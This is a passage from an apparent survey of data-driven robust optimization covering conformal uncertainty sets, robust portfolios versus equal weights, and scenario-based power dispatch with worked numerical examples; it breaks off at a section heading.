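Here mₛ is the highest mean service time that the test allows, mₐ is the lowest mean gap between arrivals, and σₛ and σₐ are upper limits on how widely service times and gaps vary. The factor √(2 ln(1/ε)) also appears in the ellipsoid's radius. For each k, the run of k customers gets its own violation probability εₖ, and these probabilities must add up to the total the manager accepts.

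The simulation used service times that averaged 3.03 and were occasionally very long, and gaps between arrivals that averaged 3.37, so the server was busy about 90 percent of the time. Each of 100 repetitions used 10,000 observations to compute an upper bound on the tenth customer's median wait. Sharing the violation probability equally among the runs of customers gave an average bound of 34.6. Choosing the shares to minimize the bound gave 25.8. This is valid because the confidence region doesn't depend on ε, so the guarantee holds for all values of ε at once. A third version, which also uses the data to limit how many customers the formula has to consider, gave 14.4.

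Kingman's classical bound, computed with sample averages in place of the true values, came to 55.1 and varied far more between repetitions. Specialists have extremely accurate methods for this queue, so Bertsimas and colleagues don't claim that their bound is the best available. Their point is that replacing the set in an existing robust model was enough to give the model a probability guarantee.

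### Sizing the set on held-out data

More recent work often starts from conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard version. A model predicts each outcome, and a score measures how far the actual outcome was from the prediction. The planner computes this score on n cases that were not used to train the model. For a coverage level q, the radius is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)q rounded up. The set contains every outcome whose score is at most the radius.

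If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The set therefore contains the new outcome with probability at least q. For 90 percent coverage with 99 held-out cases, the radius is the 90th smallest score.

The size of the reserve depends heavily on the choice of score. If the cargo planner scores past loads of 9 and 11 kg crates by their distance from the estimate, every coverage level requires the same 100 kg reserve as the box, because all the loads are equally far from the estimate. If the planner scores each load by its total excess weight, 99 percent coverage requires a reserve of about 24 kg.

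The planner also has to choose the coverage level. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, reverse the procedure. They take a set of a given size and estimate two losses: its miscoverage, the chance that the outcome falls outside it, and its regret, the extra cost of the robust decision compared with the best decision in hindsight. If a loss never exceeds B and averages L over n held-out cases, the estimate is

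(nL + B)/(n + 1),

which counts the unseen case as if it had the largest possible loss. If 12 of 99 outcomes fell outside the set, the estimated miscoverage is 13 percent. If regret averaged $150 and could not exceed $1,000, the estimated regret is $158.50. Repeating this for many sizes gives a curve of miscoverage against regret, from which the planner can choose.

On average over held-out samples, these estimates are at least as high as the true losses, but a single estimate can be too low. For 90 percent confidence in a single miscoverage estimate, Zhou and Zhu's error bound adds about 15 percentage points to it with 99 cases and 4 points with 999. A planner who picks a size from the curve has to estimate the losses for that size again on fresh data, because the choice favours sizes that looked good by chance.

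### Learning the shape from the decision

Chen and colleagues use the decision problem to choose both the shape and the size of the set. Their sets are polyhedra, regions with flat faces. The algorithm tilts the faces to minimize the worst-case loss of the resulting robust decision, and recomputes the conformal radius for each candidate shape. For the crates, this would favour a set that is narrow in the direction of total weight and wide in the others. Fitting the shape to the data tends to make a radius computed from the same data too small, so they recompute the radius on an independent sample. The exact method needs a yes-or-no variable for every data point, which limits it to small samples, and they offer an approximation for larger ones.

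In *Which Directions Matter?*, Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) start from a fixed list of possible error directions, keep the few that affect the decision most, and adjust the radius to account for this selection. If a planner keeps at most 5 of 100 directions and has 2,000 held-out samples, 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence requires a radius at roughly the 97.4th percentile of the scores.

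Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, measure forecast errors by what they cost. Suppose a planner fills the last space in a hold with whichever cargo is forecast to earn more per kilogram. If the forecasts are $10 and $5, underestimating the second cargo by $4 costs nothing, because the first still earns more. If they are $10 and $9.90, underestimating the second by $2 costs $1.90 per kilogram. A set based on the size of forecast errors treats the first mistake as more serious.

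Zhao and colleagues use an upper bound on regret as the score because they show that regret itself fails. A set built from regret contains all data for which the forecast-based plan has low regret, and every other plan has unlimited worst-case regret over that set, so the method could never recommend a change. Conformal calibration turns the upper bound into a threshold η that the forecast-based plan's regret stays below with the chosen probability. If that plan beats its closest competitor by a margin m in the forecast, its worst-case regret over the set built from the upper bound is at most η − 2m, or zero if m is at least half of η.

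They tested the method on a fractional knapsack problem, a version of the cargo problem in which the planner may load part of an item. Compared with trusting the forecast, the method reduced the 95th percentile of regret by 9.1 percent and average regret in the worst 5 percent of cases by 13.1 percent.

### Whether coverage is the right target

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object to coverage levels such as 95 percent because planners choose them without regard to the data or the objective. They see no reason to expect good out-of-sample performance from such levels, and cite earlier examples in which levels of 90 to 99 percent led to high out-of-sample costs. Their paper concerns sets of distributions, but the objection applies equally to sets of data values. They propose plotting the average cost of each decision against its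 sensitivity, the rate at which its worst-case average cost rises as the set starts to grow. The planner then picks a set size by deciding how much extra average cost to accept for a reduction in sensitivity.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026) point out in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that machine-learning predictions are often accurate, but their provable error bounds are too large to give a useful uncertainty set. Kurtz and van Parys therefore avoid choosing a single size for the set. For every size, they compare a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost any decision could achieve, and they limit this gap across all sizes.

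For example, suppose a shop forecasts demand of 100 units, and each missing unit costs $3 and each leftover unit $1. If the forecast may be off by up to 40 units, the usual robust order is 120, which costs $20 when the forecast is right. With an order of 115, the worst-case cost is at most $15 above the lowest achievable, whether the possible error is 0, 40 or anything in between. The order that minimizes this largest gap still depends on the largest error considered, and rises to 130 if errors of up to 80 are allowed.

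Coverage still has advantages. If a set contains the outcome, every constraint that holds throughout the set also holds for that outcome, regardless of how many constraints there are or whether they are concave. A forecaster who supplies one set to many users without knowing their decisions can offer little else. But for a single linear constraint, coverage requires more protection than necessary. In the normal example, the excess grows from a factor of 1.7 with two uncertain quantities to 8.5 with a hundred.

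Choosing the set's size from held-out results avoids this excess but is unreliable when failures are rare. A plan that fails 1 percent of the time will have no failures in 37 percent of samples of 100 held-out cases.

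## Robust portfolios against equal weights

In the previous section's ten-asset test, the mean-and-covariance set produced a nearly equal split. An investor could have reached almost the same portfolio without data by putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets. This rule, called equal weights or 1/N, uses no estimates, so it has no estimation error. A robust portfolio has to outperform it to justify the extra effort.

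### How an optimizer magnifies small errors

The standard alternative to equal weights is mean-variance optimization, which Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor estimates each asset's expected return and the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the returns vary and how closely they move together. The optimizer then finds the weights with the best trade-off between expected return and variance.

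DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, show how sensitive these weights are to errors in estimated returns. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20 percent, and their correlation is 0.99. The right split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the optimal weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. They become 635 percent and −535 percent when scaled to add up to 1. The negative weight is a short position, meaning the investor borrows the asset and sells it. This portfolio still has a true expected return of 8 percent, but its volatility is 26 percent.

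An error of one percentage point is small for an expected return estimated from past data. With an annual volatility of 20 percent, ten years of returns give an estimate with a standard error of 6.3 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 400 years of data. Using weekly prices hardly improves the estimate, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last price. Weekly prices do improve the estimates of variances and correlations, which is why expected returns are the hardest inputs to estimate.

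The errors also don't cancel out, because the optimizer puts the most money into the assets with the highest estimates, which are often overestimates. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, described this as a tendency to maximize the effects of input errors, and warned that unconstrained mean-variance portfolios can do worse than equal weights.

### What a set around the expected returns changes

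A robust investor replaces the estimated expected returns μ̂ with a set around them. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints*, use an ellipsoid shaped by the covariance matrix, so the set is wide in the directions where returns vary most. For a portfolio with weights w and volatility σ(w), the worst expected return in the set is

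μ̂·w − δσ(w),

where δ is the radius. The safeguard is therefore a charge for volatility. As δ grows, the charge outweighs the estimates, and the robust portfolio approaches the one with the lowest variance.

In the two-asset example, suppose the investor has ten years of returns, knows the volatilities and the correlation, and uses a 95 percent confidence ellipsoid, for which δ is 0.77. With the same risk aversion that led to the 635 and −535 percent positions, the investor would now choose about 264 and −164 percent. This is a large improvement, but the bet is still extreme because the two assets move almost together. The ellipsoid is therefore narrow in the direction of the difference between their returns, which is where the error lies.

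Uncertainty sets of other shapes give different portfolios. If each estimate may be off by half a point in either direction (a box), the short position is no longer worthwhile, and all the money goes into the first asset. A ball limits the combined size of the errors without regard to volatility, which subtracts the radius times ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, from the expected return. If the investor maximizes only the worst-case expected return, a radius of 1 point again puts everything into the first asset, a radius of 5 points gives a split of 57 to 43, and a radius of 20 points gives 52 to 48.

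### Fourteen models against 1/N

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 portfolio models against an equal-weight portfolio on seven sets of monthly returns. They measured out-of-sample performance by the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility), the certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio), and turnover (the amount of trading the strategy needs).

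None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights on any of these measures. In the 2006 draft, the best Sharpe ratios came from a minimum-variance portfolio without short positions, which ignores expected returns, but its lead over equal weights was not statistically significant in any of the seven data sets. A robust portfolio that Garlappi and Uppal had themselves designed with Tan Wang did not outperform equal weights either.

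DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data plain mean-variance optimization would need before it could be expected to outperform equal weights. With values typical of the US stock market, it would need around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors usually work with 60 or 120 months. In simulations, the models designed to deal with estimation error also needed very long histories. Optimization is more likely to outperform equal weights when there are few assets and when the best possible portfolio has a much higher Sharpe ratio than the equally weighted one.

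However, beating the estimated best portfolio is a low bar. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal weights can do it while being far from the true best portfolio.

### The case for better estimates

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that studies favour equal weights because they estimate expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible values. When the three used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios beat equal weights out of sample. In their 2025 restatement of the argument, they particularly criticize projecting the last five years' returns forward. State Street, the financial company that published the restatement, employs Turkington as head of its research arm, which Kritzman helped to found, so both have a professional interest in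 optimization.

Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, similarly find that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from a mean-variance approach, and gain more as they consider more assets. In the calculation of DeMiguel and colleagues, adding assets has the opposite effect because each one brings another poorly estimated return.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues write that they use equal weights as a benchmark and don't recommend them as a strategy, and they call for better estimates of expected returns. The two sides still dispute how often investors have such estimates. A win on one or a few data sets does little to settle this, because the choice of data may have favoured the winner. Li therefore compares equal weights with 13 mean-variance rules, all said to beat equal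 weights, on many data sets and judges the overall result.

Theory also helps explain why equal weights are hard to beat. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou show that equal weights become optimal as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. With few assets, they find that mixing equal weights with an estimated portfolio can do better than equal weights alone.

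### When equal weights are the robust choice

Equal weights can also be the solution of a robust problem. In *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) consider an investor who has an estimated distribution of returns but doesn't trust it. The investor chooses the portfolio that minimizes the highest risk over all distributions within a distance κ of the estimate. This is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one has to shift the returns to turn one distribution into the other.

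For many common risk measures, Pflug and colleagues show that the worst-case risk is exactly

(risk under the estimated distribution) + Cκ‖w‖.

The constant C depends only on the risk measure. If risk is the expected loss plus γ times the standard deviation, for example, C is √(1 + γ²). As κ grows, the second term dominates, and the investor looks for the shortest weight vector whose entries add up to 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

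1 = w₁ + … + w_N ≤ √N × ‖w‖,

so the length is at least 1/√N, and only equal weights reach this minimum. In the two-asset example, the 635 and −535 percent portfolio has a length of 8.3, compared with 0.71 for an equal split. Doubt about the distribution therefore adds almost 12 times as much to its worst-case risk. Carassus and Wiesel (2025), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximisation*, treat the same question for investors who maximize expected utility.

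Pflug and colleagues stress that they don't recommend equal weights in general. Their result suggests that the rule may do well in tests because the true distribution of returns is hard to determine.

The result also depends on the distance treating all assets alike. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, note that investors can often estimate the distribution of each asset accurately. Suppose that only the way the assets move together is unknown, short positions are forbidden, and risk means the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. In the worst case, all the assets then have their bad years together. Spreading the money gives no protection, so the robust portfolio holds only the asset with the lowest risk.

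The Effective Altruism Forum post *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* applies the equal-weights result to choices such as donations and counts doing nothing as one of the N options. If doing nothing is as uncertain as the rest, it gets only a 1/N share, so high ambiguity doesn't have to lead to inaction. But if one option's outcome is known exactly, as with cash in a safe account, that option adds nothing to the penalty, and the investor moves everything into it as κ grows. Whether deep uncertainty leads to an even spread or to inaction therefore depends on whether the default action is itself uncertain.

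### The 150 stocks and the jump

Bertsimas and Sim's budget of uncertainty, Γ, leads to another limit. They tested it on the problem of investing one dollar in 150 stocks for a year, without short positions. By their formulas, which RSOME reproduces with code, stock i returns 1.15 + 0.05i/150 dollars on average, give or take 0.0236√i dollars. Stock 1 is the safest, returning $1.150 ± 0.024, and stock 150 has the highest average return, at $1.200 ± 0.290.

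The optimal portfolio holds only stocks whose expected returns reach a cutoff, with weights inversely proportional to their possible deviations. Each holding can therefore lose the same amount of money. As Γ rises, the cutoff falls and the portfolio includes more stocks.

Suppose each stock ends at the top or bottom of its range with equal probability, independently of the others. The formulas then give the average and standard deviation of each portfolio's value.

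| Γ | Stocks held | Average value | Standard deviation | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (stock 150) | $1.200 | 29.0 cents | $1.200 |
| 5 | 88 | $1.184 | 2.5 cents | $1.171 |
| 10 | 120 | $1.178 | 1.9 cents | $1.160 |
| 15 | 142 | $1.172 | 1.5 cents | $1.153 |
| 18 to 40 | 150 | $1.168 | 1.3 cents | $1.149 to $1.127 |
| 41 and above | 1 (stock 1) | $1.150 | 2.4 cents | $1.127 |

Raising the budget from 0 to 5 lowers the average return by 1.6 cents and cuts the standard deviation by more than 90 percent. Raising it from 5 to about 17 lowers the average return by another 1.7 cents and halves the remaining standard deviation. At that point the portfolio contains all 150 stocks, with 4.3 percent of the money in stock 1 and 0.35 percent in stock 150. Between 17 and 40, the portfolio stays the same and only its guaranteed value changes. The budget for a 1 percent violation probability,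 about 29.5, falls in this range, so an investor doesn't have to choose the budget precisely.

At a budget of 41, the whole dollar moves into stock 1. The average falls by another 1.7 cents and this time the standard deviation nearly doubles, in return for a slightly higher guaranteed value. In the spread-out portfolio, each stock can lose about a tenth of a cent, so 41 simultaneous losses total 4.2 cents. A portfolio of one stock can suffer only one loss, of 2.4 cents, however large the budget is. Poss's variable budgets address this weakness.

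If the stocks are independent, stock 1 is no safer than the spread-out portfolio. Stock 1 ends the year at $1.127 half the time, while the spread-out portfolio falls below that value about once in 2,500 years. If all the stocks could fall together, stock 1 would be the right choice, because the spread-out portfolio could end the year at $1.014.

Equal weights do well in this example too. They return $1.175 on average with a standard deviation of 1.68 cents, while the budget portfolio with the same average, at Γ = 12, has a standard deviation of 1.74 cents. Each stock's variance and its expected return above $1.15 are both proportional to i, so every stock offers the same extra return per unit of variance, and no portfolio with the same average has a lower variance than the equal split. Optimizing with the ellipsoid of radius 1.5 gives the equal split. The budget, which caps the number of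 bad returns and ignores how deviations combine, gives a portfolio close to it. This example does not test protection against wrong estimates, because the returns come from the same formulas that the optimizer used.

### Recent tests on market data

Studies on real returns compare robust portfolios with equal weights less often than they compare optimized portfolios with each other. *Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support* (2025) compares a robust portfolio with its nominal version, the market index and equal weights on data from six markets. On the Japanese Nikkei 225 data, the robust portfolio had a higher average return and lower risk than all three. But the model has a parameter with five tested settings, and the best setting differed between data sets. An investor would have had to choose it in advance.

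*Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2026) compares portfolios that hold only a few assets, with and without a robustness term, using daily returns of 100 US stock portfolios from July 2004 to June 2026. Each test uses 252 trading days to estimate the inputs and the next 21 to measure the result. The robust version had the higher Sharpe ratio in most settings, though the paper doesn't claim that it is better in general. The comparison provides little evidence about whether robust portfolios beat equal weights, because the version without the robustness term also relies on estimates.

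More protection sometimes raised returns. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) tests uncertainty sets with separate size parameters for errors in the mean and the covariance matrix. The portfolio built to allow for covariance errors but not mean errors ended the test period with the most wealth. Allowing for covariance errors raised final wealth whether or not the set also allowed for mean errors.

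Wang and colleagues looked for the range of sizes in which an uncertainty set is useful, using weekly returns of 485 S&P 500 stocks from 2019 to 2023. Each week for 104 weeks, they estimated the inputs from the previous 156 weeks, chose a robust portfolio without short positions, and recorded its return the following week. They repeated this for set sizes from 0.001 to 0.05. With sizes between 0.003 and 0.047, the portfolio met both a return target and a risk limit. Below 0.003 it exceeded the risk limit, and above 0.047 it missed the return target.

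The largest useful size was thus about 16 times the smallest, but a common rule for choosing the size gives a value far above this range. The rule takes the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are assets. For 485 stocks this is about 537, more than 10,000 times the upper limit. In all six markets that Wang and colleagues tested, a set sized by this rule gave nearly the same Sharpe ratio as the minimum-variance portfolio, as expected when the penalty on volatility outweighs the estimated returns.

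| Market (number of stocks) | Minimum variance | Robust, 95 percent size | Robust, size from targets | Mean-variance, no set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX (27) | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Hang Seng (67) | −1.04 | −1.06 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Nasdaq 100 (90) | −0.05 | −0.06 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| S&P 500 (485) | −0.69 | −0.70 | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Russell 1000 (859) | −0.42 | −0.43 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Russell 2000 (1,214) | −0.67 | −0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

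To find the "size from targets", the investor names a minimum return and a maximum risk, and the optimizer finds the largest uncertainty set over which a single portfolio meets both. Wang and colleagues then used this size in the ordinary robust model, where it gave a far higher Sharpe ratio than the 95 percent size everywhere except on the German DAX.

The gain disappears when the robust portfolio is compared with one that has no protection. The plain mean-variance portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio in five of the six markets, though the margin on the Russell 1000 was negligible. The robust portfolio was ahead on the Russell 2000 by an equally small margin. The tests cover only two years, and the volatilities of about 3 percent reported for the minimum-variance portfolios are implausibly low for stocks if they are annual figures, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the reported values.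 The comparison also leaves out equal weights. Wang and colleagues found the range of sizes from 0.003 to 0.047 by looking at the out-of-sample results, which an investor choosing a size in advance can't do.

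## Dispatching generators against sampled wind forecasts

With the scenario approach, the planner does not have to choose the size of an uncertainty set in advance. The planner draws N samples of the uncertain data, called scenarios, and picks the best decision that meets the constraints in all of them. *Uncertain Convex Programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gives an explicit bound on how often such a decision fails on new data. The samples can come from historical records or a simulator, and the planner needs no formula for their distribution.

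The samples implicitly define an uncertainty set. If a constraint is linear in the data and holds for every sample, it also holds for every weighted average of the samples, so the planner is protected against every outcome in the smallest convex region that contains them.

### Why only a few samples matter

Suppose the crate planner wants to know how much capacity to reserve for 100 crates and has the recorded weights of N past loads. The smallest reserve that would have covered all of them equals the largest excess on record. Deleting any other record leaves the reserve unchanged. A support constraint is a sample whose removal changes the solution, and here there is only one. A problem is convex if any mix of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, however many samples the planner draws.

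This limits the average failure rate. If we draw one more sample, the decision fails on it only if adding it to the problem would change the solution, which makes it a support constraint of the problem with N + 1 samples. At most d of the N + 1 samples are support constraints. If all the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, the new one is as likely as any other to be a support constraint, so the chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

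That is an average over all the samples the planner might have drawn, and the actual sample may be an unlucky one. As with the sets built from statistical tests, the planner therefore sets two tolerances, ε for the violation probability and β for the chance of a misleading sample. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

chance that the violation probability exceeds ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

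The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N draws. For the crate planner, d is 1 and the bound is (1 − ε)ᴺ. A direct calculation gives the same bound, because the recorded maximum is too low only if none of the N loads came from the heaviest ε share of possible loads, and each load avoids that share with probability 1 − ε.

For ε of 1 percent and β of one in a million, the planner needs 1,375 records. If every crate weighs exactly 9 or 11 kg, the largest excess among 1,375 loads averages about 33 kg, slightly more than the ellipsoid's 30 kg. But the planner no longer has to assume that the crates' errors are independent of each other, only that the loads are.

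The bound is exact for problems that always have d support constraints, so nobody can improve it without using more information about the problem. A simpler rule asks for slightly more samples than necessary:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = one in a million, the rule gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 samples. Solving the binomial formula directly gives 643. The rule's sample count rises slowly as β falls, and lowering β to one in a billion adds only 276 samples to the 953. It rises faster with the number of decision variables, each of which adds 40. For the same d and ε, with β at one in 100,000, Campi and Garatti's binomial bound required 581 samples, while an earlier bound had required 1,344.

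### A dispatch test on a synthetic Texas grid

Grid operators decide every few minutes how much each running power plant should produce, a task known as economic dispatch. They want to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any transmission line. In look-ahead dispatch, the operator also plans for later intervals. Only the first interval's decisions are final, but they affect the later ones because a plant can change its output only at a limited rate. If wind power may drop in 15 minutes, other plants may have to start raising their output now.

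Modarresi, Xie and colleagues applied the scenario approach to this problem in *Scenario-based Economic Dispatch with Tunable Risk Levels in High-renewable Power Systems* (2018). They used a synthetic grid laid out over Texas, with 2,000 buses (the points where plants, lines and customers connect), 3,206 lines and 544 generating units, 432 of them active. Each problem covered two 15-minute intervals, the first with known data and the second with uncertain wind and solar output. Forecast errors followed a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 7 percent of the forecast in the first test. For that test they tripled wind and solar capacity, raised demand by 18 percent and left out the line limits.

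Without line limits, the uncertain constraint requires only that total supply cover total demand plus the total forecast error, so the only sampled scenario that affects the dispatch is the one with the largest shortfall. As with the crates, there is only one support constraint, so the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of plants.

| Dispatch method | Guaranteed violation probability | Observed violation probability |
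|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | none | 50.29 percent |
| 2,000 scenarios | 0.83 percent | below the guarantee |
| 10,000 scenarios | 0.17 percent | below the guarantee |
| Robust, errors limited to 3 standard deviations | depends on the set | 0 |

Modarresi and colleagues set β at one in a million and estimated the violation probabilities from 10,000 fresh scenarios. The forecast-only dispatch fails half the time for the same reason as the nominal cargo load. The published guarantees are somewhat looser than they need to be. They match the binomial formula for two support constraints, while the formula for one gives 0.69 and 0.14 percent.

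In the peak hours, the first interval cost roughly $720,000 to $860,000. Forecast-only dispatch was the cheapest. Robust dispatch was clearly the most expensive, and scenario dispatch added much less to the cost. Modarresi and colleagues plot these costs without giving percentages, so the price of robustness can't be compared with the 1.54 percent in the cargo experiment.

A simplified grid shows why the gap can be large. Suppose 100 wind farms are each forecast to produce 100 MW, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 7 MW. A robust plan that lets every farm fall short by three standard deviations at once needs 2,100 MW of reserve. But the total error has a standard deviation of only 70 MW, and the largest total shortfall in 2,000 scenarios averages about 240 MW, or about 270 MW in 10,000 scenarios. So most of the robust plan's extra cost comes from assuming that every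 farm has its worst shortfall at once.

### Discarding samples to save money

One freak scenario can make the whole dispatch expensive, so the planner may want to drop it. The planner can discard k scenarios by any rule, including the greedy one of always removing the scenario that costs the most. The guarantee then becomes

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k + d − 1.

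The sum now allows k more occurrences of the bad event, and the factor in front accounts for the planner's choice of which scenarios to drop. With one support constraint, this factor is 1. The table applies the formula to the 100 wind farms, with 10,000 scenarios and β at one in a million.

| Scenarios discarded | Guaranteed violation probability | Average true violation probability | Average reserve |
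|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 percent | 0.01 percent | 270 MW |
| 10 | 0.34 percent | 0.11 percent | 215 MW |
| 100 | 1.56 percent | 1.01 percent | 163 MW |

Dropping the worst 10 scenarios saves 55 MW, and dropping the next 90 saves another 52 MW. Modarresi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed up to 100 of their 10,000 scenarios. The first few removals can cut costs considerably, and the observed violations stayed below the guaranteed limit throughout.

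The planner should choose how many samples to discard before seeing the costs. Otherwise the chance of a misleading result can rise to β times the number of discard counts the planner was willing to accept. With 100 acceptable counts and β at one in a million, that is still only one in 10,000.

### Reading the risk off the solution

Once line limits are included, the operator can't tell in advance how many scenarios will affect the solution. The problem has two variables for each of the 432 plants, so d is 864. For a 1 percent risk, the simple rule requires about 175,600 samples, or five years of 15-minute records.

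Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, showed that the planner can instead solve the problem first and then count the support constraints. If there are k of them, the violation probability is at most 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/(N + 1)) × Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over i from k to N.

This bound also holds with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the distribution. In their example, they drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and found the smallest ball containing them all. The ball has 101 variables, 100 for its centre and one for its radius. The earlier theorem gives a bound of 15.17 percent on the share of the distribution outside the ball. Only 28 points lay on the surface, which lowers the bound to 6.71 percent. The true share outside the ball was 3.67 percent. In 500 repetitions, the true share was always below the bound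 and averaged 44 percent of it.

Finding k support constraints gives a slightly weaker guarantee than having only k variables. If the problem had always had exactly 28 support constraints, the limit would have been 5.97 percent. Campi and Garatti show that replacing d with k in the old formula gives a false result.

Modarresi and colleagues used this method in a second test, with the line limits restored, wind and solar at their normal levels, and a 5 percent change in demand to cause congestion. They drew only 870 scenarios, so the earlier theorem bounds the violation probability at 99.96 percent, which is almost no guarantee. But over the first 50 intervals of the day, each solution had only one to three support constraints. With three, the bound is 2.82 percent, and the observed violation rates were all within the bounds.

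A low number of support constraints also leaves room to discard scenarios. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) combines the two methods in an application to power systems. Removing each scenario raises the risk bound, but a solution with few support constraints and some removals can still have a lower bound than one that satisfies every scenario and has the maximum number of support constraints.

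The planner can also add scenarios until the risk is low enough. In *Data-Driven Robust Dynamic Wireless Charging Lane Planning with Tunable Profit–Risk Trade-off* (2026), a study of where to build road lanes that charge electric vehicles, the bound fell from 1.7 percent with 200 scenarios to 0.8 percent with 600, below the 1 percent target. The observed violation rate was 0.6 percent. A planner who checks the bound after each batch should divide β among the checks, since the bound could be wrong at any of them.

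Counting support constraints works only if ties are rare. If the crates weigh exactly 9 or 11 kg, two past loads may tie for the heaviest. Removing either one leaves the reserve unchanged, so the count is zero and the risk bound is too low. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) describes the assumption that rules this out as relatively mild in some problems. In convex problems, it often requires only that the distribution not concentrate probability on single points. The toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) handles ties by finding an irreducible group of constraints that reproduces the solution. This can overcount, which makes the bound cautious.

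Counting is harder for general problems. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that it typically takes time exponential in the number of samples and still gives a conservative bound. The convex theory also does not cover yes-or-no decisions, such as deciding a day ahead which plants to switch on.

### When the future differs from the samples

Modarresi and colleagues drew their test scenarios from the same distribution as the scenarios behind the dispatch, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how the dispatch would handle real wind. They also drew the errors independently, while neighbouring wind farms often share weather. If the errors of any two farms in the 100-farm example had a correlation of 0.1 but the scenarios assumed none, the total error would have a standard deviation of 231 MW instead of 70, and the 240 MW reserve would fail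 about 15 percent of the time. Samples from real records would include the correlation, which is a good reason to prefer them to a simulator.

Records become less representative as forecasts, weather and the plants themselves change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) measures such a change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. It proves that if this difference is at most ρ, the conformal guarantee weakens by at most ρ. The same holds for a dispatch, since breaking a constraint is one such event. The operator has to determine ρ, and if it is 2 percent, a 0.83 percent limit on the probability of breaking a constraint becomes 2.83 percent.

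One remedy is to use only records that resemble the present. In *Efficient Scenario Generation for Chance-Constrained Economic Dispatch Considering Ambient Wind Conditions*, Zhang, Shukla and Xie filter past scenarios by current wind conditions and add them step by step until the solution meets the required risk level. They tested the method on real wind data. Filtering leaves fewer samples, which weakens the guarantee. With one support constraint, keeping a tenth of 10,000 records raises the guaranteed limit on risk from 0.14 to 1.4 percent.

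Another remedy is to protect against every distribution close to the recorded one. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) extends the scenario guarantees to corrupted samples and to all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the sampled one. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) also uses Wasserstein distance to protect constraints when deployment data may differ from training data. Both methods require someone to choose how large a distance to allow, which is the sizing problem that the scenario approach had avoided.

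How much can be repaired depends on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on certified machine-learning classifiers that may decline to answer. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30 percent of the traffic, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data with the exact new proportions restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the outcomes changed while the inputs looked the same, reweighting could not help, because the inputs contained no sign of the change. For a grid, windier weather would be the first kind of change. A new forecasting model that errs differently in the same weather would be the second kind, and the operator would need new records to correct for it.

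### Storms that the record does not contain

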